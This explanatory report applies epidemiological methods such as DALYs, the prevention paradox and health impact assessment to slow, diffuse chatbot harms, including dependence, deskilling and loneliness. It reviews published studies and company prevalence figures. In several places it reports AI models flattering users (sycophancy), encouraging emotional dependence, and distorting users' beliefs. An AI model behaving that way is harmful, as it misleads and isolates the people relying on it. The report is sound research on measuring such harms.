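# Counting the slow, widespread harms of AI alongside acute safety failures

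## What AI safety metrics count and what they miss

Developers, regulators and outside testers use AI safety metrics to describe how often an AI system causes harm or helps a person cause it. Most of these metrics count acute failures, which are single identifiable events such as a crash or a dangerous answer. AI systems may also cause diffuse harm, a small or slow loss spread over many people and visible mainly in population figures. Possible examples are emotional dependence on a chatbot, skills that fade because people stop practising them, and less walking in cities where a driverless taxi is always near. Epidemiologists have long counted such losses from other exposures, and their methods are the obvious ones to try on AI.

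Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the chatbot model Claude Fable 5.1, a report of test results released with the model in September, includes a typical measure of acute failures. The company sent the model single prompts that were harmful or clearly broke its usage policy, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted the share of replies that did not help with the harm. On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, the share was 99.53%. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a different kind of harm, found in a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to an AI assistant showed weaker conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and were not significantly more efficient. The study is small, but even if its result is wrong, Anthropic's test could not detect such a loss of skill, because it leaves out harmless requests such as fixing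 code, even if a novice makes them every working day.

### What the headline figures record

A headline safety metric is the figure that a developer or regulator publishes first when describing a system's safety. For chatbots, it is often the rate of disallowed answers. Security testers count successful attacks. For example, Gray Swan, a firm that probes AI systems for weaknesses, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 on 200 harmful or dual-use queries. Anthropic reports that the attacker got useful information on two of them. Operators of self-driving cars publish crashes per million miles. Incident databases collect reports of specific things that went wrong.

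In each of these cases, a tester can identify an event or output, decide whether it counts, and usually find its cause. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 94.67% without the claude.ai system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's words), almost two percentage points lower than that of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release. Anthropic traced most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one scenario, it declined to name an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. An engineer can read such a reply, change an instruction and rerun the same prompts the next day.

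Slow harms are harder to count than acute failures. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, group the reasons under visibility, attribution and measurement. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual change in a user's confidence or willingness to consider other views may not leave as clear a trace. The cause is also harder to establish. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. Evaluators must also choose an outcome, a period and a baseline before they measure anything, and an average can hide a subgroup that is doing badly.

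Li and colleagues' position paper argues from social media research and offers no new measurements of AI users. Its main warning, which rests on logic alone, is that a sample of outputs with nothing unacceptable in it does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. Longer test conversations have the same limitation. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays the user, following a specification that the company's policy experts wrote, and a simulated user cannot lose skills or stop seeing friends.

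The company does examine some model behavior that bears on dependence. Its reviewers noted that in conversations about disordered eating, the new model was less likely than its predecessor to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. They counted this as an improvement, partly because it may lead users to consider other sources of support. But this observation concerns the model's wording, and the card has no section on dependence or lost skills among users. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety*, a summary of a workshop on chatbot harms, reports that participants wanted to distinguish harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that lead to them. A promise of constant availability is a possible mechanism, while seeing friends less often is an outcome that researchers would have to study users to detect.

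Relying too much on AI can lead to both acute failures and diffuse harm. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output or inappropriately handing over a decision on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgment and learning. When lawyers filed a court brief with six non-existent case citations, their overreliance was recorded as an incident, but no incident list will show lawyers gradually losing the ability to research a case unaided. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to search 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database for overreliance, counting an entry only when all three agreed. They found that the number of cases had grown as AI spread, but this kind of search can find only reliance that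 led to something reportable.

A slow harm can also end in an acute event, as when a person dies by suicide after months of growing dependence on an AI system. An evaluator who counts both kinds of harm must be careful to count that death only once.

Not every slow change is a harm. Li and colleagues mention studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions, and good advice is supposed to change people. To count a change as a harm, an evaluator has to first name an adverse outcome and then show that the system contributes to it.

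### How much attention slow harms receive

Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, tried to measure the imbalance. They collected technical reports, system cards and similar documents from 2022 to 2025 for seven model families: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek. They searched the text for keywords on topics from toxicity and chemical weapons to deskilling and addiction, then read the hits to check that each word was used in the relevant sense. A topic counted if the developer discussed it, tested for it or meant to reduce it, a low bar. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the start, while cybersecurity and weapons received more attention in the last two years of the period. They found that the effects of over-reliance on AI, on both users' thinking and their mental health, were "distinctly underplayed".

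Their other search covered the titles and abstracts of papers at the main AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics). Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to cognition and mental health. More than 2,000 papers that year concerned AI safety in some form, and ten is less than 0.5% of that number. They found two papers on addiction in these proceedings and none on deskilling.

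The keyword count is approximate. The authors did not check the conference hits by hand, because there were thousands, and they say they care more about the general trend than the precise numbers. Their printed list for deskilling has just three entries: "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". Their list for addiction includes "over-reliance" with a hyphen, so an abstract that spells it "overreliance", as Ibrahim and colleagues do, would match only through some other word. The count could also include irrelevant papers, since "dependence" is a common term in statistics. Still, even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be about one paper in 180.

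The choice of venues matters more than the spelling. Much of the evidence on lost skills that Chalkidis and Søgaard review appeared elsewhere, including in a gastroenterology journal and at a conference on human-computer interaction. Their count therefore measures what technical AI researchers publish at their own conferences, not what is known about these harms. The search of developers' documents has a similar gap because companies also publish outside their model reports. OpenAI, for example, has released estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of emotional reliance.

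Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations for the imbalance, but say the list rests heavily on their own perception. Companies attend first to what the law already covers, such as discrimination and illegal content. They also have commercial reasons to work on factual errors and offensive replies, because they want people to trust the product and feel comfortable with it, whereas encouraging people to use it less reduces traffic. Some threats are more tangible than others, and a decline in someone's thinking is harder to identify early than a toxic sentence. Researchers under pressure to publish prefer problems on which they can expect progress, usually those with labelled data and established tests. Academics tend to follow the industry, which has the money, the computing power and much of the talent.

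Counting papers cannot show which of these explanations is right. The ones about tangible threats and easy progress agree with Li and colleagues' argument, and they would apply even to a company with no commercial motive. The legal explanation, at least, can be tested. In 2026 China's internet regulator issued interim measures on human-like AI services. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, these include mental risk assessments and limits on usage time, although the exact scope is unclear. If legal duties direct companies' attention, Alibaba and DeepSeek should start writing about dependence sooner than their American competitors do.

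### A common unit

Neglect is no evidence of size. A harm that few people study may turn out to be trivial, and to compare it with a rate of crashes or dangerous answers an evaluator needs a unit that can hold both. Public health has one in the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which the World Bank brought into wide use with its *World Development Report* of 1993. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, through early death or through ill health. (Health impact assessment, a structured procedure for judging how a project or policy will affect a population's health and who bears the effects, supplies the order of work.) The total has two parts, years of life lost (YLL) and years lived with disability (YLD):

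DALY = YLL + YLD

YLL = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

YLD = people in a health state × disability weight

The disability weight is a number from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. Researchers derive it from surveys in which people compare descriptions of health states. In this form, the YLD formula covers one year, so a person who spends six months in the state counts as half a case.

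Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year an AI product causes the deaths of two people who could each have expected to live 40 more years. It also leaves 5,000 users in slightly worse health for the whole year, with a disability weight of 0.02. The deaths account for 2 × 40 = 80 years of life lost (YLL), and the worse health accounts for 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 years lived with disability (YLD). The total is 180 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and counting only the deaths would capture less than half of it. If the disability weight were 0.01 instead, the worse health would account for only 50 YLD, well below the 80 YLL from the deaths, so whoever sets the weight can determine which harm looks bigger.

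Both formulas leave out the hard part, which is estimating what would have happened without the product (the counterfactual). The 5,000 must be people who would otherwise have been well. DALYs also cover only health. A programmer who can no longer debug unaided is not ill, so that loss has a disability weight of zero unless it leads to an illness.

### Many people at small risk

The mild state could outweigh two deaths in this example because so many people were in it. Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, made the general argument in papers from 1981 and 1985 that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. He used Down's syndrome as an illustration. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of the babies and therefore 51% of the cases. Mothers aged 40 and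 over had at least 18 times the risk but only 13% of the cases.

Rose's "prevention paradox" follows from this arithmetic. As *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* restates it, a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each participant. Other papers, including *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, use the name for the arithmetic itself. That paper gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for most of the disease burden because there are so many of them. The paradox also helps explain why attention goes to people who appear to be at high risk, who are the intuitive ones to help. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* calls the result an "individualising pull" on prevention.

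A product used by millions can carry a small risk that goes unnoticed. Rose cited a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though it caused fatal complications in only about one per 1,000 patients a year. A doctor with a few dozen patients on the drug would have had little chance of noticing the harm.

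*The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* limits the claim to some conditions, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 10,000 at high risk of some harm and 990,000 at low risk. The figures are again invented, and only the low-risk users' rate of harm differs between the rows.

| Risk to each low-risk user | Risk to each high-risk user | Cases among 990,000 low-risk users | Cases among 10,000 high-risk users |
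|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 | 990 | 500 |
| 0.1 in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 | 99 | 500 |

In the upper row, two thirds of the cases come from people whom nobody would have identified as vulnerable. In the lower row, five sixths come from the vulnerable group, so an evaluator who looked only there would miss few cases. The low-risk group produces more cases than the high-risk group whenever the ratio of their sizes, low-risk to high-risk, exceeds the ratio of their risks, high-risk to low-risk. Here the low-risk group is 99 times as large, so it produces more cases when its risk is 50 times smaller but not when its risk is 500 times smaller.

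For chatbots, the main question is how much risk light users face. If an hour a week carries a tenth of the risk of ten hours, light users may well produce most of the cases. If use below some threshold does no harm, they produce none, however many there are. If the cases differ in severity, the evaluator also has to weight them before adding them up.

That small risk also becomes harder to detect as a product spreads. Rose wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing patients with healthy people would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because the two groups would still differ in inherited susceptibility but not in smoking. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI. If nearly everyone in a group uses it, as may soon be true of students or programmers, comparing members will mostly show who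 is susceptible. To measure the product's effect on the whole group, an evaluator will need a comparison group that uses it less, or records from before it arrived.

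## Choosing which harms to assess and what to compare them with

A chatbot might affect its users' sleep, posture, friendships and spelling, and nobody can study everything. Public health officials face the same problem when a council plans a road or a government plans a tax, so they use health impact assessment to sort the possible effects before anyone measures them.

### The steps and who takes part

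Guides split health impact assessment into four, five or six stages, but the World Health Organization's *Health impact assessment (HIA) methods* finds no important difference between them. In screening, assessors decide whether an assessment is needed or is unnecessary because the effects are already known or negligible. In scoping, they choose which effects and populations to study, pick their methods and write terms of reference. In appraisal, they gather evidence and estimate the effects on each group. They then report their findings and recommend changes. After the decision, they monitor what happens, partly to check their predictions.

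Recommendations are not always followed. The Institute of Public Health's *Health Impact Assessment Guidance* for Ireland and Northern Ireland distinguishes recommendations, which a developer may ignore, from measures the developer has committed to. After a 2006 assessment of Belfast's draft air quality plan, someone at the local authority said that most of the suggestions had gone into the plan but not all had been fully carried out. Other organisations were responsible for them, and no law required anyone to act.

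A harm can be assessed before the evidence for it is conclusive. When the Institute assessed a proposed Irish tax on sugar-sweetened drinks in 2012, studies of whether the drinks cause weight gain contradicted each other and were of low or medium quality. The assessors set out both the likely benefits and the doubts, and Ireland introduced the tax in 2018.

Assessors are meant to start while a proposal can still be revised. Chatbots are already in use, so an assessor would have to treat the next change, such as a new version, a memory feature or a launch to teenagers, as the proposal.

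WHO advises assessors to begin by identifying everyone with a stake, and to give the public's views the same weight as expert opinion and scientific data. The Institute suggests a steering group of at most 12 people that includes those who will make the decision, and it wants members to declare conflicts of interest, such as developer-funded research. Winkler, Viliani and colleagues (2021), in *Health Impact Assessment International Best Practice Principles*, distinguish people who benefit from a project from those it affects but does not benefit. For a chatbot, the second group includes friends who see less of a user, and patients whose doctor relies on the system. The Stanford workshop on chatbot harms brought together researchers, companies, policymakers and public health experts. A health impact assessment would add users, former users, parents, teachers and the developer's employees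 who can change the product.

### From product feature to outcome

The Institute provides a short screening form that two or three people can complete. They judge whether the proposal is likely to affect population health significantly through each of six influences on health, such as lifestyles, communities and health services. A single "yes" moves the proposal past screening. A general chatbot would get a "yes" under communities, because it might change how much time people spend together. WHO's two grounds for stopping do not apply, since researchers do not already know the effects and have not shown them to be negligible. A new colour scheme for the same chatbot would stop at screening.

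Choosing which harms to assess starts with a list of candidates. Laurence Amand-Eeckhout's *Health and wellbeing in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists risks and benefits by age group. For young people, the risks include emotional dependency, weaker critical thinking, poor sleep and less physical activity, and the benefits include support at any hour. For older people, the risks include dependency and reduced human contact, and the benefits include companionship and easier communication with family.

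The assessor then draws a causal chain for each candidate harm. The Institute's version runs from a source, through a pathway, to a receptor, its term for the people affected. With a chatbot, the source is a product feature and the pathway is a change in people's behavior.

| Concern | Product feature | Change in behavior | Possible outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Always available, remembers past conversations, replies warmly | User confides in the chatbot and sees friends less | Loneliness, depression | Keep |
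| Deskilling | Completes tasks on request | User stops practising | Worse work without AI, sometimes with injury or illness to others | Keep |
| Lost physical activity | Answers questions on a phone or laptop | User sits instead of moving about | Heart disease, diabetes | Drop for now |

An effect stays in the assessment if it is likely and potentially significant. The Institute counts an effect as likely when the scientific literature supports a plausible link, the assessors judge it probable in the setting, and the developer has not already committed to a measure that prevents it.

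The physical activity pathway fails for chatbots at its middle step, where chatbot use would have to replace active time. Someone who asks a chatbot a question would probably have typed it into a search engine otherwise, also sitting down. Amand-Eeckhout's summary links excessive or poorly designed AI use to inactivity, but the fuller passage, on young people, attributes it to reliance on digital environments in general, which is weak support for a separate effect of chatbots. If time-use diaries showed chatbots replacing active hours, the assessor should restore the pathway, and the Institute advises keeping the scope under review for such cases. The pathway stays in for driverless taxis because a ride can replace a walk to the station.

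Deskilling may harm someone other than the user. When a doctor gets worse at reading scans, for example, the health loss falls on the patient whose tumour is missed. If nobody's health suffers, the evaluator can still report the lost ability in a unit other than DALYs.

A developer can also block a pathway through the product's design. The Institute notes that protective measures usually act on the pathway, because removing the source would mean abandoning the project. If a company prevents its chatbot from acting as a companion to anyone under 18, the assessor can drop that route to teenage dependence from the assessment, provided the company has committed to the measure and it works.

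### Which harms to keep

A plausible pathway may still lead to a trivial effect. The Institute's criteria for the size of an effect include how many people it reaches, how severe it is, how long it lasts and whether it reverses. Under its guidance, a small change can also be important if the population is large or highly vulnerable, which is Rose's point about many people at small risk.

An evaluator can apply these criteria quickly by calculating a ceiling for each harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people use a chatbot daily and that at most one in 1,000 could become mildly unwell from dependence, for half a year, with a disability weight of 0.02. The ceiling is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 100 DALYs a year. If the same number of people got sore wrists for a week, with a weight of 0.005, the ceiling would be about one DALY, so the evaluator could exclude sore wrists without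 running a study.

The ceiling is not enough on its own to decide which harms to assess. A harm with a low total may be worth keeping if it is hard to reverse. Someone who has neglected friends for a month can call them, but a trainee who never learned to debug may not get another chance to learn. A low total can also hide a heavy loss in one group, such as isolated teenagers. It makes sense to start with harms whose causes the developer can change, because the results can lead to a redesign. The other harms should still be assessed, because a regulator or a school needs to know the size of a harm even if it comes with any useful chatbot.

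### Counting each harm once

The harms of dependence on a chatbot are easy to count more than once because one can lead to another. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 users to see less of their friends, 200 of them become lonely as a result, and 20 of those 200 then become depressed. Adding the figures gives 1,220 harms, although only 1,000 people were affected.

The rule is to count each person once for any period, in the worst health state the pathway has led to. Here that means 180 lonely people and 20 depressed ones, assuming the weight for depression already covers the loneliness that comes with it. The lost time gets no weight because it affects a health total only through what it causes. An evaluator who thinks time with friends matters in itself can report the lost hours separately.

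Double counting also happens when evaluators add up attributable fractions. An attributable fraction is the share of an outcome in a population that would not have occurred without a given exposure. Fractions for different causes overlap, since removing any one of several causes might have prevented the same case. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, show that for ischaemic heart disease in the European Union the fractions add up to about 270%. For two causes with fractions *a* and *b*, they recommend:

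combined fraction = 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

This formula assumes that the causes act independently. When one cause acts through the other, analysts first multiply *a* by (1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of the first cause's effect that occurs through the other. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates DALYs worldwide, assumes that drinking little milk does harm only through low calcium intake. It therefore sets *m* to 1, so low milk intake adds nothing to the fraction for calcium.

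Suppose that lost contact with friends accounts for 10% of depression in some group and loneliness for 8%. Adding them gives 18%, and the formula for independent causes gives 17.2%. If three quarters of the effect of lost contact comes from the loneliness it causes, the combined share falls to 10.3%.

The value of *m* has to be estimated from data, and there is little data on chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. They concluded that reduced in-person contact mainly explained the link between heavier use and lower well-being, but their estimates are less clear. On a standardised scale, the association between intensity of use and well-being was −0.02 through in-person contact and −0.06 by other routes. The second estimate was not statistically significant, but the true value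 may not be zero. At face value, only about a quarter of the association ran through lost contact. If the association is causal at all, an evaluator who set *m* to 1 on this evidence could miss most of the harm.

### What would have happened otherwise

Calling a harm an effect of a chatbot means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot, or with a different version of it. Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues (2024), in *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies*, explain that both sides of the comparison must concern the same population at the same time. Comparing loneliness today with loneliness five years ago would attribute to chatbots the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

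In the essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Ben Tappin argues that researchers and journalists often forget to ask what a chatbot replaces. His main example is a study in the journal *Science* of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Participants used either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot to discuss a real quarrel. Those with the sycophantic one ended up more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. But in one experiment the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Few people would otherwise take their quarrel to such an adviser. They might go to a spouse or a friend, who may flatter them too. The study's finding that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did has a similar limit, because the humans were mostly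 advice columnists and strangers on Reddit.

Tappin concludes that a chatbot's effect depends on the alternative, which can even determine whether the effect is positive or negative. In experiments on public knowledge, people who used a chatbot held more accurate beliefs than people given no information and did about as well as people who searched the web. They sometimes did worse than people who read material by experts. Tappin says the correct comparison for judging chatbots' effect on society is whatever people would have been doing otherwise.

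That is right for that question, but a safety evaluator has other questions to answer. A chatbot can be better than the evening of television it replaces and still do harm that its developer could easily prevent. The invented figures below show the share of one group of users who would be lonely after a year, in four versions of the same year.

| What the group uses | Share lonely after a year | Effect of the current version by comparison |
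|---|---|---|
| Current version | 22% | |
| No AI | 24% | 2 fewer lonely people per 100 |
| Earlier version | 20% | 2 more per 100 |
| Safer design | 19% | 3 more per 100 |

All three effects are real. A government deciding whether to encourage chatbots needs the comparison with no AI, and a developer deciding whether to release an update needs the comparison with the earlier version. The comparison with a safer design measures the harm the developer could avoid.

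Researchers can approximate "no AI" by paying people to stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They blocked more than 30 assistants so that participants could not switch to a popular competitor. When a single company withdraws a product, people can switch, so "no AI" is the wrong comparison. Rigaud and colleagues describe the same problem with a ban on the chemical bisphenol A, which manufacturers might replace with bisphenol S, another possible hazard. A trial like this also cannot remove AI from everyone else's life, so, as Tappin observes, the friend a participant would have called may be busy with a chatbot.

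Comparing a model with an earlier version is easier to arrange, because a developer can randomly assign users to the old and new versions during the same weeks. But comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline. If each of five releases made one more user in 100 lonely, every update would look almost harmless while the total reached five in 100. Comparing every release with the same old version would reveal the trend.

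The safer design has to be one that a company could actually offer, so a chatbot told to condemn its users would not qualify. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, a study of Nigeria, describes a classification by Murray and Lopez that separates the lowest risk possible in theory from a "feasible" minimum that some population has already achieved. If a competitor's chatbot produced less dependence among similar users, that would be good evidence of what is feasible.

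Evaluators should state the comparison next to the result, because a different comparison can reverse it. Lawmakers do not always specify the comparison they intend. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to decisions they "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin could not find what "otherwise" refers to in the Act or its guidelines, even though companies that break this rule face fines of up to 7% of global turnover.

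Finding out what a chatbot replaces takes separate research, because usage logs alone cannot show it. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) uses logs that cover both assistants and search engines, but it cannot establish whether AI displaces search because the logs do not record what users would have done without the assistant. Logs also miss whatever happens offline. Tappin recommends borrowing methods from research on social media, including time-use diaries and trials in which people abstain. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 7.7% of the long-abstention group's written answers about their social lives mentioned turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The true share may be higher, because the answers were open-ended and some participants may not have thought to mention it.

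### Counting benefits on the same terms

In the table above, the current version prevents some loneliness compared with no AI, and an evaluator has to count that benefit. WHO tells assessors to look for favourable effects as well as harmful ones, so that decision-makers can strengthen the favourable ones. Leaving out benefits would also bias the total, because a chatbot that relieved loneliness in most users and worsened it in a few would appear only as a cause of loneliness.

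Assessors should measure benefits and harms against the same baseline, in the same unit, over the same period and to the same standard of evidence. Tappin's essay describes a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in which users improved more than people on a waiting list. Being told to wait may make symptoms worse, so the trial could overstate the benefit for people who would otherwise have had treatment or carried on without it. A developer cannot subtract dependence from relief if it measures relief against a waiting list and dependence against last year's model.

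A net effect can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. If a chatbot relieves the loneliness of 100 older people and makes 100 teenagers equally lonely, the net effect is zero, yet a developer could keep the benefit and restrict the product for teenagers. Winkler and colleagues' definition of health impact assessment includes how effects are distributed within a population, so the evaluator should report gains and losses for each group before adding them up.

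## Measuring how many people are exposed

After choosing the harms and the comparison, an evaluator needs to count the people the system reaches. Exposure means how much, how often and in what way a person uses an AI system, or how the system affects someone who doesn't use it. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from air pollution research. Personal exposure is a person's direct use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure happens whether or not a person chooses to use AI, as when an algorithm sets their wait in an emergency department or decides their insurance claim.

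People often don't know about their ambient exposure, so evaluators can't measure it just by surveying them. Evaluators have to find out which hospitals, insurers or schools use which systems and when they started, then compare places or periods. People can also be exposed through someone they know. For example, a heavy chatbot user may spend less time with a friend who has never used a chatbot. A study that sorted people only by their own use would count that friend as unexposed. It would then underestimate the harm, because some of the people in its comparison group had also been harmed.

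### Who uses AI, how much and for what

Parikh and colleagues list five things to record about a person's own exposure: access, the tools used, intensity, purpose and dependency. Dependency is also one of the harms under study, so an evaluator who counts it as part of exposure can no longer test whether use leads to it. It is safer to record it separately.

For the United States, the figures come from a 2025 survey of 1,163 adults by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. An estimated 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. About 20% of college-educated adults used AI daily, against 8% of those without a college education. Health-related use differed by race and ethnicity, with 30% of Black adults, 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults reporting it, although these subgroups were small. An evaluator worried about bad medical advice would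 therefore look at a different population from one worried about heavy use in general. All these figures are probably too low by now.

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support or companionship depend heavily on the question asked. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) collects several surveys of American teenagers. In one, 13% reported using generative AI for emotional support, while in another 52% reported regularly using AI for companionship. Among adults, 16% of Americans said they had used AI for companionship, and an estimated 8% of people in the UK use it for "emotional purposes" every week. The 16% figure includes anyone who has ever used AI this way, so it is a poor guide to how many people are at risk today.

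An average alone does not show how heavily most people use a service. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes chat histories from 130 users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika. The mean was 439 conversational turns per user and the median was 47, so a few people with very long histories account for much of the total. Reporting how many users fall into each band of use would let an evaluator apply a different risk to each band.

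*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) suggests that frequency and changes in use over time may be better signs of dependence than session length. The young adults classed as dependent typically reported using chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Someone who checks a chatbot for one minute 20 times a day would look like a light user in a study that recorded only minutes.

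All of these figures except the chat histories are self-reported, and people misjudge their digital habits. Parikh and colleagues recommend checking survey answers against usage data from phones. Company logs don't depend on memory, but they cover only users, so they include no unexposed people for comparison, and they stop tracking anyone who quits. Parikh and colleagues liken studying AI's health effects from such data to studying smoking "using only data from cigarette purchasers".

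Surveys are often too small to measure rare problems. If 0.15% of adults had some problem, a survey of 1,163 people would include, on average, fewer than two of them. Researchers would need a random sample of about 67,000 people to find 100. Surveys are therefore good for estimating how many people use AI and for what, but only the companies have large datasets on rare problems among users.

### What the companies have published

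The most widely used figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of three kinds of trouble, then estimated how often those signs appeared in ChatGPT traffic.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
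| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. Adding the rows would not give the total number of people in trouble, because some users show more than one sign. In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

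OpenAI defines emotional reliance as a concerning pattern of use, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Its published figure is for "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which sounds broader. The company gave no sample size and no error rates for its detection system. It reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether the model's replies were desirable, but this does not measure how reliably anyone can identify an emotionally reliant user.

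Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto have published far more about their method. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to give someone false beliefs or lead them to judgments or actions that do not reflect their own values. A small model first discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of disempowerment potential and on four related factors, including attachment and dependency.

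Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality was the most common of the three kinds, at 0.076% of conversations. The larger model was also used to check for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

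Disempowerment overlaps only partly with the harms in this report. Sharma and colleagues count deskilling only when people need the lost skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS does not count as disempowered. Their dependency factor is closer to emotional reliance, though it also covers people who rely on Claude for practical decisions. They analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependency, about 0.26% of the sample.

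Later publications from both companies add little on prevalence. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, raises the number of weekly users to more than 900 million but gives no new estimate of how many are emotionally reliant. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April, which filtering for unique users reduced to about 639,000. Roughly 6% of these sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. These figures help judge how many people receive flattering advice, but Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

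Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend by classifying more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially after May 2025, both overall and within the riskiest topics. But the people who choose to rate conversations may have changed during the year, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. To track changes over time, a company should keep a sample of conversations from each period, with users' permission, and run every new classifier on the old samples too.

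### Messages, conversations, users and years

Anthropic's 0.26% is a share of conversations and OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of people active in a week, so the two figures would not be comparable even if the companies had used the same definition. They therefore don't show that Claude users are more dependent.

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot every week, each sending 50 messages across ten conversations. In a given week, 15 of them show signs of emotional reliance, each in ten messages spread over four conversations. These numbers are invented but match OpenAI's two rates for emotional attachment.

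| Unit | Flagged | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 150 | 500,000 | 0.03% |
| Conversations | 60 | 100,000 | 0.06% |
| Users in one week | 15 | 10,000 | 0.15% |

The same 15 people produce all three rates. If they wrote twice as many flagged messages, the message rate would double while the number of people stayed the same. If everyone else started using the chatbot for spreadsheets as well, the message and conversation rates would fall without anyone being better off.

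Weekly figures also don't establish how many people the problem affects in a year. If the same 15 people show signs every week, the annual figure is still 0.15%. If a different 15 do so each week, it is 780 people, or 7.8%. Because DALYs count the time people spend in a state, the evaluator needs a total in person-years. Both cases come to 780 person-weeks, or 15 person-years, provided that each flagged person is unwell for the whole week. But a person could be flagged after a single miserable evening, and someone who has been dependent for months may write nothing revealing in a particular week.

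Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' sense of reality. That is almost 28 million conversations a year, but the number of people could be much smaller because one person caught up in a conspiracy theory might account for dozens of them. The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so their data do not show how many people are involved. A company could estimate the number by following a random sample of consenting users for several months and recording when each episode starts and ends.

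### Scores for the model's answers

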